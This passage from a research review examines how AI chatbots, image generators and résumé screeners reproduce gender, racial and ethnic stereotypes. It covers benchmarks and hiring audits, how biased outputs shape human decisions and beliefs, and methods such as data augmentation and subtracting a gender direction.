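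People show a similar tendency. In experiments by FeldmanHall and colleagues (2016), which Bolzoni and Capraro cite, participants were more willing to sacrifice a man than a woman. The models may have learned this tendency from human writing. Their answers favour women in the imagined emergency but could still reflect the stereotype that women are weak and need protection.

The experiment used one English sentence with four variations. Each model answered that sentence consistently over fifty repetitions, but another wording might give a different result. Other studies that Bolzoni and Capraro review make it less likely that the tendency is specific to this question. Bajaj and colleagues (2024) gave models matching short stories with a male or a female protagonist, and GPT, Llama, Mistral and Claude models judged the women more favourably in 68% to 85% of cases, depending on the model. Si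 and colleagues (2026) gave ten recent models conflicts with the genders swapped, and the models described men more punitively for the same conduct. Lam and Mesch (2026) found a narrower effect in sentencing recommendations. Several models were more lenient towards women who had committed violence against a partner, but not towards those who had committed other offences.

### How a user's style changes the reply

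Gender can also affect the help a user receives. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 rewrite each in two styles. One style was more direct, and the other used more of the features that linguists associate with women's writing, such as "maybe", "isn't it?", "we" and "lovely". GPT-4, Gemma 2, Mistral 7B and a small Llama 3 model then answered both versions. All four models predate 2025, so the results may not hold for current chatbots.

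Replies to woman-associated requests tended to use shorter words and simpler language. GPT-4's emails scored 60.2 for formality after these requests and 63.1 after direct ones, on a measure that compares noun-like with verb-like words. Its job applications scored 66.0 and 67.7. Asking GPT-4 to sign off with a typical man's or woman's name made almost no difference. A man who hedges would therefore get the same simpler reply as a woman who does. This resembles indirect more than direct discrimination, because the model reacts to a style that women use more often.

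Van Koevering and Field checked whether the models were just copying the complexity of the request, and found that this explained at most about a third of the variation in the replies. The artificial rewriting is a bigger concern. Human raters scored the woman-associated requests 3.35 for realism on a five-point scale, and the direct ones 4.33. Many of the woman-associated requests also asked the model to work "together" with the user. In the paper's example of a reply to such a request, the model first says it would be happy to help, and then drafts the email. That opening counts towards the formality score even though it isn't part of the email.

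Simpler language is not necessarily worse in an email, so the researchers had GPT-4 compare the writers of 105 pairs of documents. It judged the writer of the document from the direct request more competent in 25 pairs and the other writer in 11, with 67 ties and 2 unusable answers. In *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work* (Dunham, 2026), Van Koevering said that the AI chose the output from man-associated prompts "most of the time", but for competence this is true only if ties are excluded.

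### African ethnic groups

Tests written in the United States miss many ethnic stereotypes that matter elsewhere. *AfriStereo* (Le Beux, Audu and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,163 stereotypes by asking 107 volunteers from Senegal, Kenya and Nigeria which ones they knew. It paired each stereotype with its opposite, for example "Maasai are warriors" with "Maasai are not warriors", and checked which sentence a model gave the higher probability. A model with no overall preference would favour the stereotype in half of the pairs. Nine of the eleven models favoured it significantly more often, in 63% to 78% of pairs, with the highest share in Llama 3.2 3B.

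These figures are weak evidence about ethnicity. Only 184 of the stereotypes concern ethnic groups, and the preference was less consistent for them than for age or profession. The opposites also often contain "not" or an uncommon word such as "uncaring". A model might assign a higher probability to "are warriors" than to "are not warriors" for any people, whether Maasai or Danish, so 50% may be the wrong baseline. The models date from 2019 to 2024, and none has more than about 7 billion parameters.

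*SAFARI* (Verma, Ammah and colleagues, 2026) tested larger and newer models. Interviewers telephoned 410 people in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa and spoke to them in their preferred language. They recorded 3,534 stereotypes in English, and translators translated most of them into 15 other languages. The stereotypes include claims that the Ewe of Ghana and the Kamba of Kenya practise witchcraft and that the Igbo of Nigeria love money.

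The percentages in SAFARI come from an inference test. The model is given two sentences, one with a trait and one with a group, and has to classify whether one follows from the other. For a Kenyan stereotype in the dataset, the sentences might be "A lazy person bought a car" and "A Mijikenda person bought a car". Neither follows from the other, because the buyer could be anyone. An answer that one does follow endorses the stereotype. A rate of 20% means that the model made this mistake in a fifth of the test items, not that a fifth of what it writes about Kenyans is stereotyped.

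The table gives the rate in English first, then the rate in a language of the country:

| Model | Kenya (Swahili) | Ghana (Akan) | Nigeria (Hausa) | South Africa (Zulu) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.1 / 16.8 | 4.5 / 7.8 | 8.1 / 9.3 | 2.5 / 3.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 22.0 / 17.0 | 9.3 / 19.5 | 7.8 / 16.8 | 4.5 / 4.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 23.6 / 19.8 | 9.2 / 9.6 | 8.8 / 17.0 | 5.7 / 5.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36.2 / 38.8 | 21.4 / 34.4 | 18.7 / 30.7 | 16.0 / 18.6 |
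| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21.8 / 20.6 | 12.9 / 27.2 | 11.0 / 16.0 | 7.2 / 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.5 / 26.9 | 14.1 / 29.5 | 15.8 / 30.2 | 12.1 / 17.8 |

Each company's later model has a higher rate than its earlier one in 23 of 24 comparisons. Google's Gemini 3 Pro has the highest rates. Four of the paper's authors work at Google, so they had no commercial reason to exaggerate that result.

It is less clear that the newer models are more prejudiced. They may have learned more about Kenyan and Ghanaian ethnic groups, so they recognise stereotypes that an older model would miss. They may also be more likely to classify one sentence as implying another, whatever the subject. Verma and colleagues could have separated these explanations by pairing each group with traits that nobody associates with it, but they report no such control. The two Claude models also differ in size and price, so comparing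 them does not isolate the effect of being newer.

The rates also cover more than ethnicity. Of the 3,534 English stereotypes, 1,919 are about ethnic groups, and many of the others are about women, men, or professions such as the police. The stereotyping rate is higher in the local language than in English in 17 of the 24 cells, including every one for Ghana and Nigeria. Verma and colleagues instead emphasise that stereotyping is often higher in English, and suggest that models handle the local languages too poorly to give meaningful answers. Testing only in English would miss some of the stereotyping, as it would with StereoTales.

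SAFARI shows that leading models of late 2025 sometimes treat an African ethnic stereotype as a valid inference, but how often this affects ordinary conversations is unknown. StereoTales comes closer to ordinary use, but it groups people from large regions together, which hides differences between peoples such as the Igbo and the Hausa. Le Beux and colleagues list SPICE, an Indian collection of stereotypes that covers caste, but such a collection does not by itself show what current models write. In a test by Next, three chatbots presented Roma people as dangerous, but the test was too small to show how often chatbots do this.

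### Pictures and video

Early image generators produced heavily skewed pictures of people at work. Bianchi and colleagues (2023) found that DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion's pictures of occupations matched historical stereotypes more closely than the current workforce. Luccioni and colleagues (2023) examined 150 occupations in Stable Diffusion and other generators, and most of the people in the pictures were White, male or both. Drawing equal numbers of women and men would not have corrected differences in how they were portrayed. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) describes an analysis of more than 15,000 DALL-E 2 pictures in which women in mostly female jobs smiled and tilted their heads down more often than men did.

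Gupta and Brown (2026) compared four versions of Stable Diffusion in *Newer Is Not Fairer*. They generated 8,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations, ten historically male and ten historically female, and used a program called DeepFace to classify the people. In the United States, women hold about half of the jobs in these occupations when each occupation is weighted equally.

| Version | Men in the pictures | Shortfall of women against the US workforce | White people in the pictures |
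|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0% | 27.1 points | 56.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3% | 27.6 points | 57.1% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 81.0% | 31.2 points | 60.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1% | 20.4 points | 62.0% |

Stable Diffusion greatly underrepresents women in some occupations. Women are 82% of American social workers but appeared in 22% of version 2.1's pictures of them. They are 48% of scientists but appeared in 1% to 18% of the pictures, depending on the version. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium improved in several occupations. It drew mostly women in seven of the ten historically female jobs, while earlier versions did so in two to four. But 98% of its pilots were men, up from 80–88% in earlier versions.

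The apparent setback in Stable Diffusion XL may be partly due to how it was tested. Gupta and Brown generated every picture at 512 by 512 pixels, although Stability AI designed that version for pictures four times as large. They also used a DeepFace setting that assigns a gender even when the program finds no clear face. One author checked 50 pictures and agreed with DeepFace on 48, which is reassuring, though the sample was small. Gupta and Brown did not compare the ethnic figures with the workforce, so the figures do not establish which groups were underrepresented.

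Despite the title, the newest of the four versions dates from 2024. Gupta and Brown made only a small comparison with OpenAI's more recent GPT-image-1, using 100 pictures of the five most stereotyped occupations. They report that 68.5% showed men, compared with 84.5% for Stable Diffusion. The first figure cannot be exact, since any share of 100 pictures is a whole percentage, and GPT-image-1 received one wording of the prompt instead of five. The comparison suggests some progress but does not measure it well.

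*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) tested more recent commercial image generators with prompts that didn't mention occupations. Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 were each asked 400 times for a photorealistic picture of "a person", and as often for "a human being", "an individual" and "someone". Gemini mostly drew women, while GPT mostly drew men. More than 96% of the 3,200 people looked white, which is a clear case of omission, since no plausible reference population for a product sold worldwide is 96% white.

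Other image generators have shown the opposite bias. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) compared five generators and found that DALL-E 3 drew mostly Asian people, and mostly women in several roles, without being asked for diversity. The other four, Gemini Imagen, Stable Diffusion XL Turbo, Grok-2 Image and FLUX.1-dev, drew nurses and teachers mostly as women. Most of the five drew chief executives, software engineers and athletes mostly as men. The best-known example of the opposite bias came in February 2024, when Google suspended Gemini's ability to draw people after it had drawn Black men as Nazis. These pictures were historically inaccurate and offensive to the people they were meant to include. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) attributes them to an excessive attempt at inclusion.

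The evidence on video is more limited. *Gender Bias in Text-to-Video Generation Models* (2025) tested OpenAI's Sora with twelve terms. Sora's videos showed nurses and secretaries overwhelmingly as women, and doctors and chief executives mostly as men, as early image generators did. Twelve terms cover little of what people ask for, and OpenAI has since replaced that version of Sora.

### What has improved, and why results conflict

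Chatbots no longer underrepresent women among the human characters they invent. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025, cited in Bolzoni and Capraro) found that ten models over-represented women across occupations. In StereoTales, about 60% of GPT-5.4's characters were women. OpenAI's models have also become more balanced on the children's phrases. In 2024, Fulgu and Capraro found that GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o attributed masculine phrases to girls far more often than feminine phrases to boys. GPT-5.5 does not show this imbalance.

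Women are abundant in these stories, while only 2.2% of the animals were female, but the prompts were different. A correction that works only for human characters would produce both results. Developers have had years of criticism about how models portray doctors and nurses, and much less about how they portray animals. Finkley and colleagues chose animals partly because they thought developers would not have prepared for them.

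Counting women also reveals little about the roles a model gives them. Suppose a model writes 100 stories about a secretary and 100 about a carpenter, and 95 of the secretaries and 25 of the carpenters are women. Women are then 60% of the characters, so a study that looked only at totals would find that the model favours women and would miss the strong stereotype in their occupations.

Conclusions about representation also depend on what a model's images are compared with. About 9% of American pilots are women, while women made up 12–20% of the pilots drawn by the three older versions of Stable Diffusion. These models therefore showed a larger share of women than the workforce has, but less than half.

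Finally, small changes in a prompt's wording can produce large differences in a model's output. Gupta and Brown used five neutral prompts for each occupation, such as "a photo of" and "a headshot of". The share of men varied between prompts with an average standard deviation of 13 percentage points in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and 10 in version 1.5. Each share was based on only 20 pictures, so chance accounts for much of the variation. In text, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found that irrelevant changes to a prompt's context could weaken or remove the link between a model's answers and gender stereotypes. Two studies that use different prompts can therefore disagree about the same model even if both teams counted correctly.

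## How stereotyped outputs affect decisions and beliefs

Stereotyped outputs can harm people by influencing decisions, such as the ranking of job applications, or by changing what readers believe about a group. Researchers have often measured the first step in each case, such as the score a model gives an applicant or the answer a person gives just after looking at pictures. They have rarely checked whether real applicants lost jobs or real users changed their opinions as a result, so the later steps are mostly assumed.

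### Swapping names on job applications

Economists used name-swap audits on employers long before anyone used them on models. They send out equally good applications under different names and count the replies. In a Boston and Chicago experiment published in 2004, applications with names typical of White Americans received 50% more callbacks than those with names typical of Black Americans, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. A later experiment with about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies found a gap of 1.6 points. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, used the later experiment's design with 14 language models in place of the employers.

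They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and invented pairs of applicants with the same education, work history, age and gender but different names. The model saw one applicant at a time and had to answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. The racial gap is

(pairs where only the White name got a yes − pairs where only the Black name did) / all pairs.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points, or (953 − 443) / 24,024, and men by 1.92 points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names, and nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. Of the 12 later models that Gao and colleagues tested for gender, ten favoured women, by 0.2 to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

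Gao and colleagues think that changes in post-training reversed the older bias. That is plausible, but their study includes only one model from before 2024 and does not compare base models with post-trained ones.

A small gap between groups can also hide arbitrary treatment of individuals. Llama 3.1 8B gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total, although its net gap was only 3 points. Most of these differences cancel out between the groups, but an individual applicant can still lose an interview because of a name.

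### Why the audits disagree

An earlier audit, *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024), found a strong preference for White names in three embedding models, which turn a whole document into a vector. A program then compares each résumé with a job description by cosine similarity and selects the closest 10%. The researchers added names to more than 500 real résumés and ran 27 tests, one for each combination of model and occupation. White names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. Men's names had an advantage in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. White men's names were favored over Black men's in every test.

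These percentages count tests, so they don't mean that a White applicant beats a Black one 85% of the time. The results also depend on how common the names are. To reflect the American population, Wilson and Caliskan chose White names that were about 5.5 times as frequent in a large text collection as the Black men's names. When they used equally frequent names, Black names had the advantage in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. The models may therefore favour names more for being common than for being White. Applicants with rare names would still be disadvantaged, but the developer would mainly need to correct a bias towards common names.

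Other audits found that models favour women. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), An, Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100. Compared with similarly qualified White men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, White women 0.22 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower. A comparison by race alone would have shown a gap of just 0.07 points, because the higher scores for Black women nearly cancel the lower ones for Black men.

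The same team published a larger version in 2025, adding GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), the researchers' summary on VoxDev, reports that all five models favoured women and most scored Black men below White men.

Even a gap of 0.30 points out of 100 can affect who is accepted. GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so the gap is equivalent to marking down about 6 in every 100 Black men by five points. If an employer accepted everyone with at least 80 points, about 35% of applicants would pass. Compared with White men, Black men would be 1.4 percentage points less likely to pass, while Black women would be 1.7 points more likely and White women 1.4 points more likely.

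This calculation uses measured scores but an assumed cut-off. The researchers also estimate that such biases could affect about 150,000 Black men and a million women in the United States. That estimate assumes that employers across the country choose entry-level staff this way.

| Audit | Models | Task | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | Three embedding models | Rank résumés by similarity to a job description | Mostly favoured White names, but not when names were equally common | Favoured men more often than women |
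| An and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Score résumés from 0 to 100 | Black men lower, Black women higher | Favoured women |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Answer yes or no | Favoured White names | Favoured men |
| Gao and colleagues | 13 later models (12 for gender) | Answer yes or no | No gap, or favoured Black names | Mostly favoured women |

GPT-3.5 favoured women in one audit and men in another, so a model's age cannot fully explain why audits disagree. Differences between OpenAI's several versions of GPT-3.5 cannot fully explain it either. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* cites two résumé audits of the same version. One found extensive gender and racial bias, while the other found neither but did find discrimination by pregnancy and political affiliation. The wording of the prompt and the content of the résumés evidently matter a great deal.

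The type of model probably matters too. Human raters can penalise obvious discrimination in a chatbot, but developers train embedding models mainly to give related documents similar vectors. This would explain why the embedding models favoured men and most of the recent chat models favoured women, but the audits differ in too many other ways to be sure.

Results also depend on what researchers compare. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés with names to the same résumés without names. One Gemini model scored an underqualified résumé lower with a name than without one, for Black, Hispanic and White applicants alike. One Claude model scored a good résumé higher with a name than without one, for both men and women. An audit that compared groups only with each other could miss both effects.

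An employer learns little from an audit of the same model with a different prompt, so it would have to test its own prompt on the kind of applications it receives. Such testing has become more urgent now that applicants in the United States have sued over a screening tool.

### When a model labels text

Companies and researchers also use language models to label large amounts of text, for example to find toxic posts or angry customers. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, March 2026) tested whether a name in the text changes the label. Törnberg inserted names typical of five ethnic groups in the United States (Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic and White) into 211 short biographies. Nineteen models then answered 39 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person was intelligent, lazy or hireable.

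With about four million answers, Törnberg could compare how often the models answered "yes" for a minority name and for a White name in the same text:

| Name | Label | Difference from White names, percentage points | Models leaning this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Aggressive | +1.2 | 18 of 19 |
| Black | Self-disciplined | −6.0 | 18 of 19 |
| Asian | Intelligent | +4.3 | 17 of 19 |
| Asian | Confident | −3.6 | 18 of 19 |
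| Hispanic | Poor | +2.2 | 18 of 19 |
| Arab | Warm | −2.4 | 16 of 19 |
| Arab | Hireable | +7.6 | 19 of 19 |
| Black | Hireable | +3.1 | 19 of 19 |

Most of these differences are small. Only 116 of the 2,964 combinations of model, group and question showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests, and the result for Black names and aggression was significant in only one model. The agreement among models is more persuasive, but it is weaker evidence than 18 independent studies would be, because all the models were given the same biographies and trained on similar text.

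Törnberg then gave the models 35 short texts in both standard American English and African American English. The differences were far larger. The share of "yes" answers for African American English was 77 percentage points lower for "professional", 69 points lower for "educated", 31 points lower for "hireable" and 9 points higher for "toxic".

The models rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable, and those who wrote in a Black dialect as much less hireable. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias that is easiest to audit. This fits the earlier finding that models praise African Americans by name while linking their dialect with laziness, but he could not check whether developers had corrected the bias because he tested no base models. The dialect also changes every sentence, whereas a name changes only a word or two. Many readers would call a text with "ain't"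 informal without thinking less of the writer, so the result for "professional" is weaker evidence of prejudice than the one for "educated".

The experiment measured the labels but not how people used them. A platform that deleted every post a model labelled toxic would probably delete too many posts in African American English. A sociologist who used a model to measure anger online might overestimate it among Black writers. A developer who steered a model to treat names equally might fix neither problem.

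### People who follow a model's advice

Many employers have a person review the software's recommendations, though 21% of companies in a 2024 survey said they rejected applicants without human review. When a ranking is biased, who gets an interview therefore often depends on whether the reviewer corrects it.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested how biased AI recommendations affect hiring decisions, using 528 people recruited online in the United States. Most were not professional recruiters, but many had some hiring experience. Participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two of the four qualified candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the group. The fifth candidate was unqualified. All the candidates had men's names, and the researchers wrote the "AI" recommendations to control the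 bias.

For high-status jobs, participants chose more White than non-White candidates this often:

| Recommendations | Choices with a White majority |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Balanced | 49% |
| Moderately favouring White candidates | 75% |
| Only White candidates | 90% |
| Moderately favouring non-White candidates | 25% |
| Only non-White candidates | 9% |

The moderate bias was based on how real embedding models handled similar résumés, and participants reproduced it almost exactly. Even participants who thought the advice was poor changed their choices. Taking an implicit association test beforehand seemed to make participants about 13% more likely to choose against a stereotype, but none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant.

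Participants had to choose three people, so the 90% figure counts anyone who accepted both recommended White candidates and added a qualified non-White one as favouring White candidates. White candidates' share of the interview places rose from about 50% without advice to about 63% with it. Participants had little reason to disagree with the advice because the candidates were designed to be equally good. The experiment took about 25 minutes, so it cannot show whether people would become more sceptical after months of using such a tool.

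Professionals were much less compliant in an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). The 1,411 participants worked in human resources or banking in Italy or Germany. Each chose between applicants in 12 pairs, either alone or with grades from one of two programs, which were small statistical models, not foundation models. The "generic" program used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, while the "fair" program ignored gender and nationality. The researchers paid participants according to how well a chosen applicant had performed in a real task.

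Even when a program clearly preferred one applicant, participants chose that person only about 55% of the time, but this weak influence still changed the pattern of choices. Without advice, participants favoured women. With the fair program, this preference disappeared, and with the generic one, they discriminated against women and Italians. They followed the generic program as readily as the fair one, although the researchers had told them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The European Commission (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

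The two experiments differ in many ways, so no single difference explains the gap between their results. One likely reason is that applicants in the European study differed from one another in education, income and interview score, which gave participants other grounds for choosing. Advice probably matters most when a reviewer sees little else to separate the candidates, as may happen at the bottom of a shortlist.

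### Pictures and beliefs

In the advice experiments, participants could follow a recommendation without changing their beliefs about any group. Other researchers have tested beliefs more directly, mostly with pictures from Google searches.

Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, showed 130 Americans pictures of people in four occupations that few of them would know: chandler, draper, peruker (a wigmaker) and lapidary (a gem cutter). Men made up 90% of the people in some sets and half in others. The researchers took these proportions from Google's results for the word "person" in countries with high and low gender inequality.

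Before seeing the pictures, participants tended to assume that a worker in any of these jobs was a man. Afterwards, they thought a woman more likely in 58% of cases if they had seen a balanced set, and in 31% if they had seen a mostly male one. The published statistics imply that, when they then chose between a male and a female applicant, they chose the woman about 64% of the time after balanced pictures and 39% after mostly male ones. Two further experiments, with 137 and 128 people, included sets in which 70% of the people pictured were women, and these sets moved participants' choices towards women.

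These effects are large partly because the jobs were unfamiliar. Someone who has never heard of a peruker (a wigmaker) and sees nine men and one woman has a decent reason to guess that most perukers are men. The same pictures would probably have less effect on beliefs about nurses, whom participants have met. Choosing the male applicant is harder to justify, since the pictures do not show who is better at making wigs. Participants also answered shortly after one exposure, so the experiments do not show how long the effect lasts.

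Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, compared the gender balance of occupations in pictures and text. On a scale from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men), 685 American occupations averaged 0.08 in official employment figures, 0.15 in Google Images and 0 in news text. One reason images and text differ is that a writer can mention a doctor without specifying a gender, which is hard to do in a photograph.

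The researchers then recruited a representative sample of 450 Americans, of whom 423 finished the task. One group searched for pictures of 22 occupations, another searched Google News for written descriptions of them, and a control group searched for unrelated things such as guitars. After each search, participants rated which gender they associated with an occupation. Those who searched for pictures reported stronger gender associations than those who searched for text. The study used ordinary search results, so applying its finding to generated content is an inference. If the finding does hold there, a skewed image generator would strengthen gender stereotypes more than a chatbot that writes "the engineer" and leaves out the pronoun.

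*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 participants, in which people who interacted with a biased AI system became more biased themselves. The effect was significantly greater than when people interacted with each other. The paper attributes the difference to AI systems' tendency to amplify the biases they learn and to people perceiving AI systems differently from other people. Participants were often unaware of the influence. Because people cannot easily correct for an influence they have not noticed, a warning to "check for bias" may do little.

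### From output back into training data

Generated text and pictures can also influence later models, because people post them online, where developers collect training data. Developers also use models to write training examples and to label or filter data. If such a filter rates African American English as unfavorably as the models in Törnberg's experiment did, the next model's training data will contain less of the dialect.

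A simple calculation shows when this could make a stereotype stronger. In the earlier example, a temperature of 0.5 raised the share of nurses called "she" from 70% in human text to 84% in the model's output. Suppose the developer trains the next model on a mixture of human and generated text, and repeats the process:

| Generated share of the training text | "She" in the 1st new training set | 2nd | 3rd | Long run |
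|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 71% | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| 50% | 77% | 81% | 82% | 83% |
| 100% | 84% | 97% | 99.9% | 100% |

If most of the text still comes from people, the stereotype grows a little and then levels off. It takes over completely only if the developer uses no new human text, which is unlikely for a large model. But the calculation assumes that people go on writing "she" 70% of the time. If reading generated text changes how people write, as the experiments by Glickman and Sharot suggest it might, the human part of the data will shift too, and the stereotype will level off at a higher point.

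Small groups can also disappear from a model's output by chance. If one story in 1,000 has a Roma character and a model writes 1,000 stories, there is a 37% chance that none will include one. A later model trained only on those stories could not learn that such characters exist. Including fresh human text in the training data prevents this too.

The feedback loop can also run in the opposite direction. Some chatbots already make most of their human characters women, so their stories would raise the share of women characters in the next training set. Feedback tends to preserve whatever bias the models have, including an overcorrection. Its strength depends on how much generated text developers allow into the training data and how they filter it, and the leading companies do not publish this information.

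### What months of ordinary use might do

The main gap in this evidence is that it does not show whether months of ordinary use change stereotypes across a whole population. The experiments above measured people's answers during or soon after a short task. *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content* (2026) questioned people twice, five days apart, about gender-biased statements from Google's autocomplete, but it tested how people judge such statements rather than how months of exposure affect their beliefs.

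Vlasceanu and Amodio found that a search for "person" returned more pictures of men in countries with greater gender inequality, first across 37 countries and then across 52. Comparisons between countries cover whole populations, but they cannot show whether the pictures reinforce the inequality or just reflect it.

Sceptics can make a good case that stereotyped outputs have little effect on beliefs. People see thousands of workers in films, advertisements and daily life, and a few chatbot answers add little to that. Americans' beliefs about who does which job are also close to what Google's pictures show. On the scale from −1 to 1, the pictures were only 0.025 more male than public opinion, so they have little room to make the average person more biased. Finally, many current chatbots favour women in hiring tests and over-represent them in stories, so their influence may partly offset older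 stereotypes.

Even small effects add up when a billion people use the same few systems. The comparison with other media is also becoming less clear, because advertisers and publishers now use these models to make some of their pictures and text. Averages across all groups can hide a larger effect on beliefs about one of them. Public opinion about engineers may be hard to change, but a French teenager who has never met a Roma person may learn a good deal about Roma people from a chatbot, much as the American participants learned about perukers.

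The sceptic's argument is much weaker for decisions than for beliefs. A screening tool can lose someone an interview on its first day of use, even if it changes no one's opinion. The sceptic may be right about beliefs where the groups and occupations are familiar, but the short experiments cannot show whether this is so.

A long trial could test whether stereotyped outputs change people's beliefs. Researchers would randomly assign people to one of two versions of a chatbot, one with more stereotyped outputs than the other, and measure their beliefs before, during and after several months of use. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of ten percentage points in a belief that half of people hold, they would need about 400 people per group. To detect a shift of one point, they would need about 39,000 per group. Only the companies that run the chatbots could easily manage a trial of that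 size, and they would have to give tens of thousands of people a version that the companies themselves believed to be more prejudiced.

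## Methods for removing bias and how well they work

A developer can try to reduce stereotypes by changing the training data, the model's weights or activations, the post-training, or the instructions that accompany a user's request. A deployer that rents a closed model can usually change only the instructions and the documents it submits. Most published methods improve the score on the test their inventors chose, but results on other tests and measurements of any capabilities the model lost are more informative.

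### Changing the training data

Developers can use word lists to filter out offensive pages, but these filters disproportionately remove text about women. They also miss stereotypes that build up from inoffensive sentences, such as one about a nurse hanging up her coat.

Rebalancing changes how often each kind of sentence appears in the training data. Suppose a dataset has 70 sentences in which a nurse is "she" and 30 in which a nurse is "he". The developer can delete 40 of the sentences about women, which removes two fifths of the material on nurses. Or the developer can repeat the sentences about men until there are 70, which makes the model more likely to memorise them.

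Counterfactual data augmentation avoids both problems. The developer keeps every sentence and adds a copy with the genders swapped, which gives 100 nurses of each gender. "The nurse said she would check the dose" becomes "The nurse said he would check the dose", which is just as plausible. But the same program turns "She was pregnant when she joined the ward" into "He was pregnant when he joined the ward", which is wrong for almost all men. It would also change sentences about Marie Curie to describe her as a man. Swapping is harder in languages where more words mark gender, such as French. To swap the gender in "Une infirmière compétente est arrivée" ("A competent nurse has arrived"), a program has to change four of the five words.

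The retraining experiments on pronouns are the best evidence that swapping works, although the narrower swap left some of the bias in place. A complete swap also removes facts from the training text. Most American pilots are men, for example, but a model trained only on evenly swapped text could not learn this. Ethnic terms are harder to swap cleanly than pronouns. Swapping also requires retraining the model, so in practice a change to the pretraining data usually has to wait for the next model.

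### Subtracting a gender direction

Developers can instead edit what the model has already learned. The method that Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed in 2016 for word vectors starts from pairs such as "he" and "she". The differences between the vectors in such pairs point in roughly the same direction, which the researchers call the gender direction, g. For every word that should be neutral, a program then removes the part of its vector w that lies along g:

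w' = w − (w·g)g

Here g has length 1, and w·g is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in w and g. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. If g is (0.6, 0.8) and "nurse" is (1, 0.5), then w·g = 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1. The new vector is (1, 0.5) − (0.6, 0.8) = (0.4, −0.3). Its product with g is 0.24 − 0.24 = 0, so by this measure "nurse" no longer leans towards either gender.

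The same treatment moves "receptionist" from (1.4, 0.2) to (0.8, −0.6) and "captain" from (−1, −0.5) to (−0.4, 0.3). All three words now score 0 on the gender direction. But "nurse" and "receptionist" still point the same way, and "captain" points the opposite way, so a program can still sort them into the old groups.

*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) found that word vectors keep much of their gender information after debiasing. The study used the 500 most female and 500 most male words, as ranked by the original vectors. A program given no information about gender sorted the debiased vectors into two clusters, which matched the original genders for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. A classifier trained on 1,000 debiased words then identified the original gender of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy, when guessing would have given 50%. Another method, which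 trains vectors so that most of the gender information ends up in one number that users can discard, did worse, and the classifier's accuracy was 96.5%.

These tests used the most strongly gendered words, including "bra" and "breastfeeding", whose link with women is not really a prejudice, so the figures overstate the bias that remains in ordinary words. But occupations also kept much of their bias. The correlation between a job's original bias and the number of male-leaning words among its closest neighbours fell only from 0.75 to 0.61 after treatment. A résumé filter built on the treated vectors could learn to prefer words typical of men's careers without ever using "he" or "she".

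Subtracting the gender direction from word vectors did not hurt performance on standard word-similarity tests, but it achieved little beyond a perfect score on the measure it was designed to change. Gonen and Goldberg write that the gender direction is a way to measure a word's association with gender but does not determine it.

### Editing a chatbot's activations

A modern language model computes a new list of numbers, called activations, for each token at every layer, rather than using one fixed vector per word. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) showed that a simpler remedy failed, then tried a version of the subtraction method on these activations.

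The simpler remedy was to include a warning against bias in the prompt. The researchers gave models 111 real résumés for jobs in information technology, with names and pronouns that signalled a Black or White woman or man, and asked whether to interview the applicant. Every prompt contained one of four warnings, one of which explicitly ruled out discrimination in favour of disadvantaged groups as well as against them. In this simple setting the warnings seemed to work, and the gaps in interview rates stayed below 2 percentage points.

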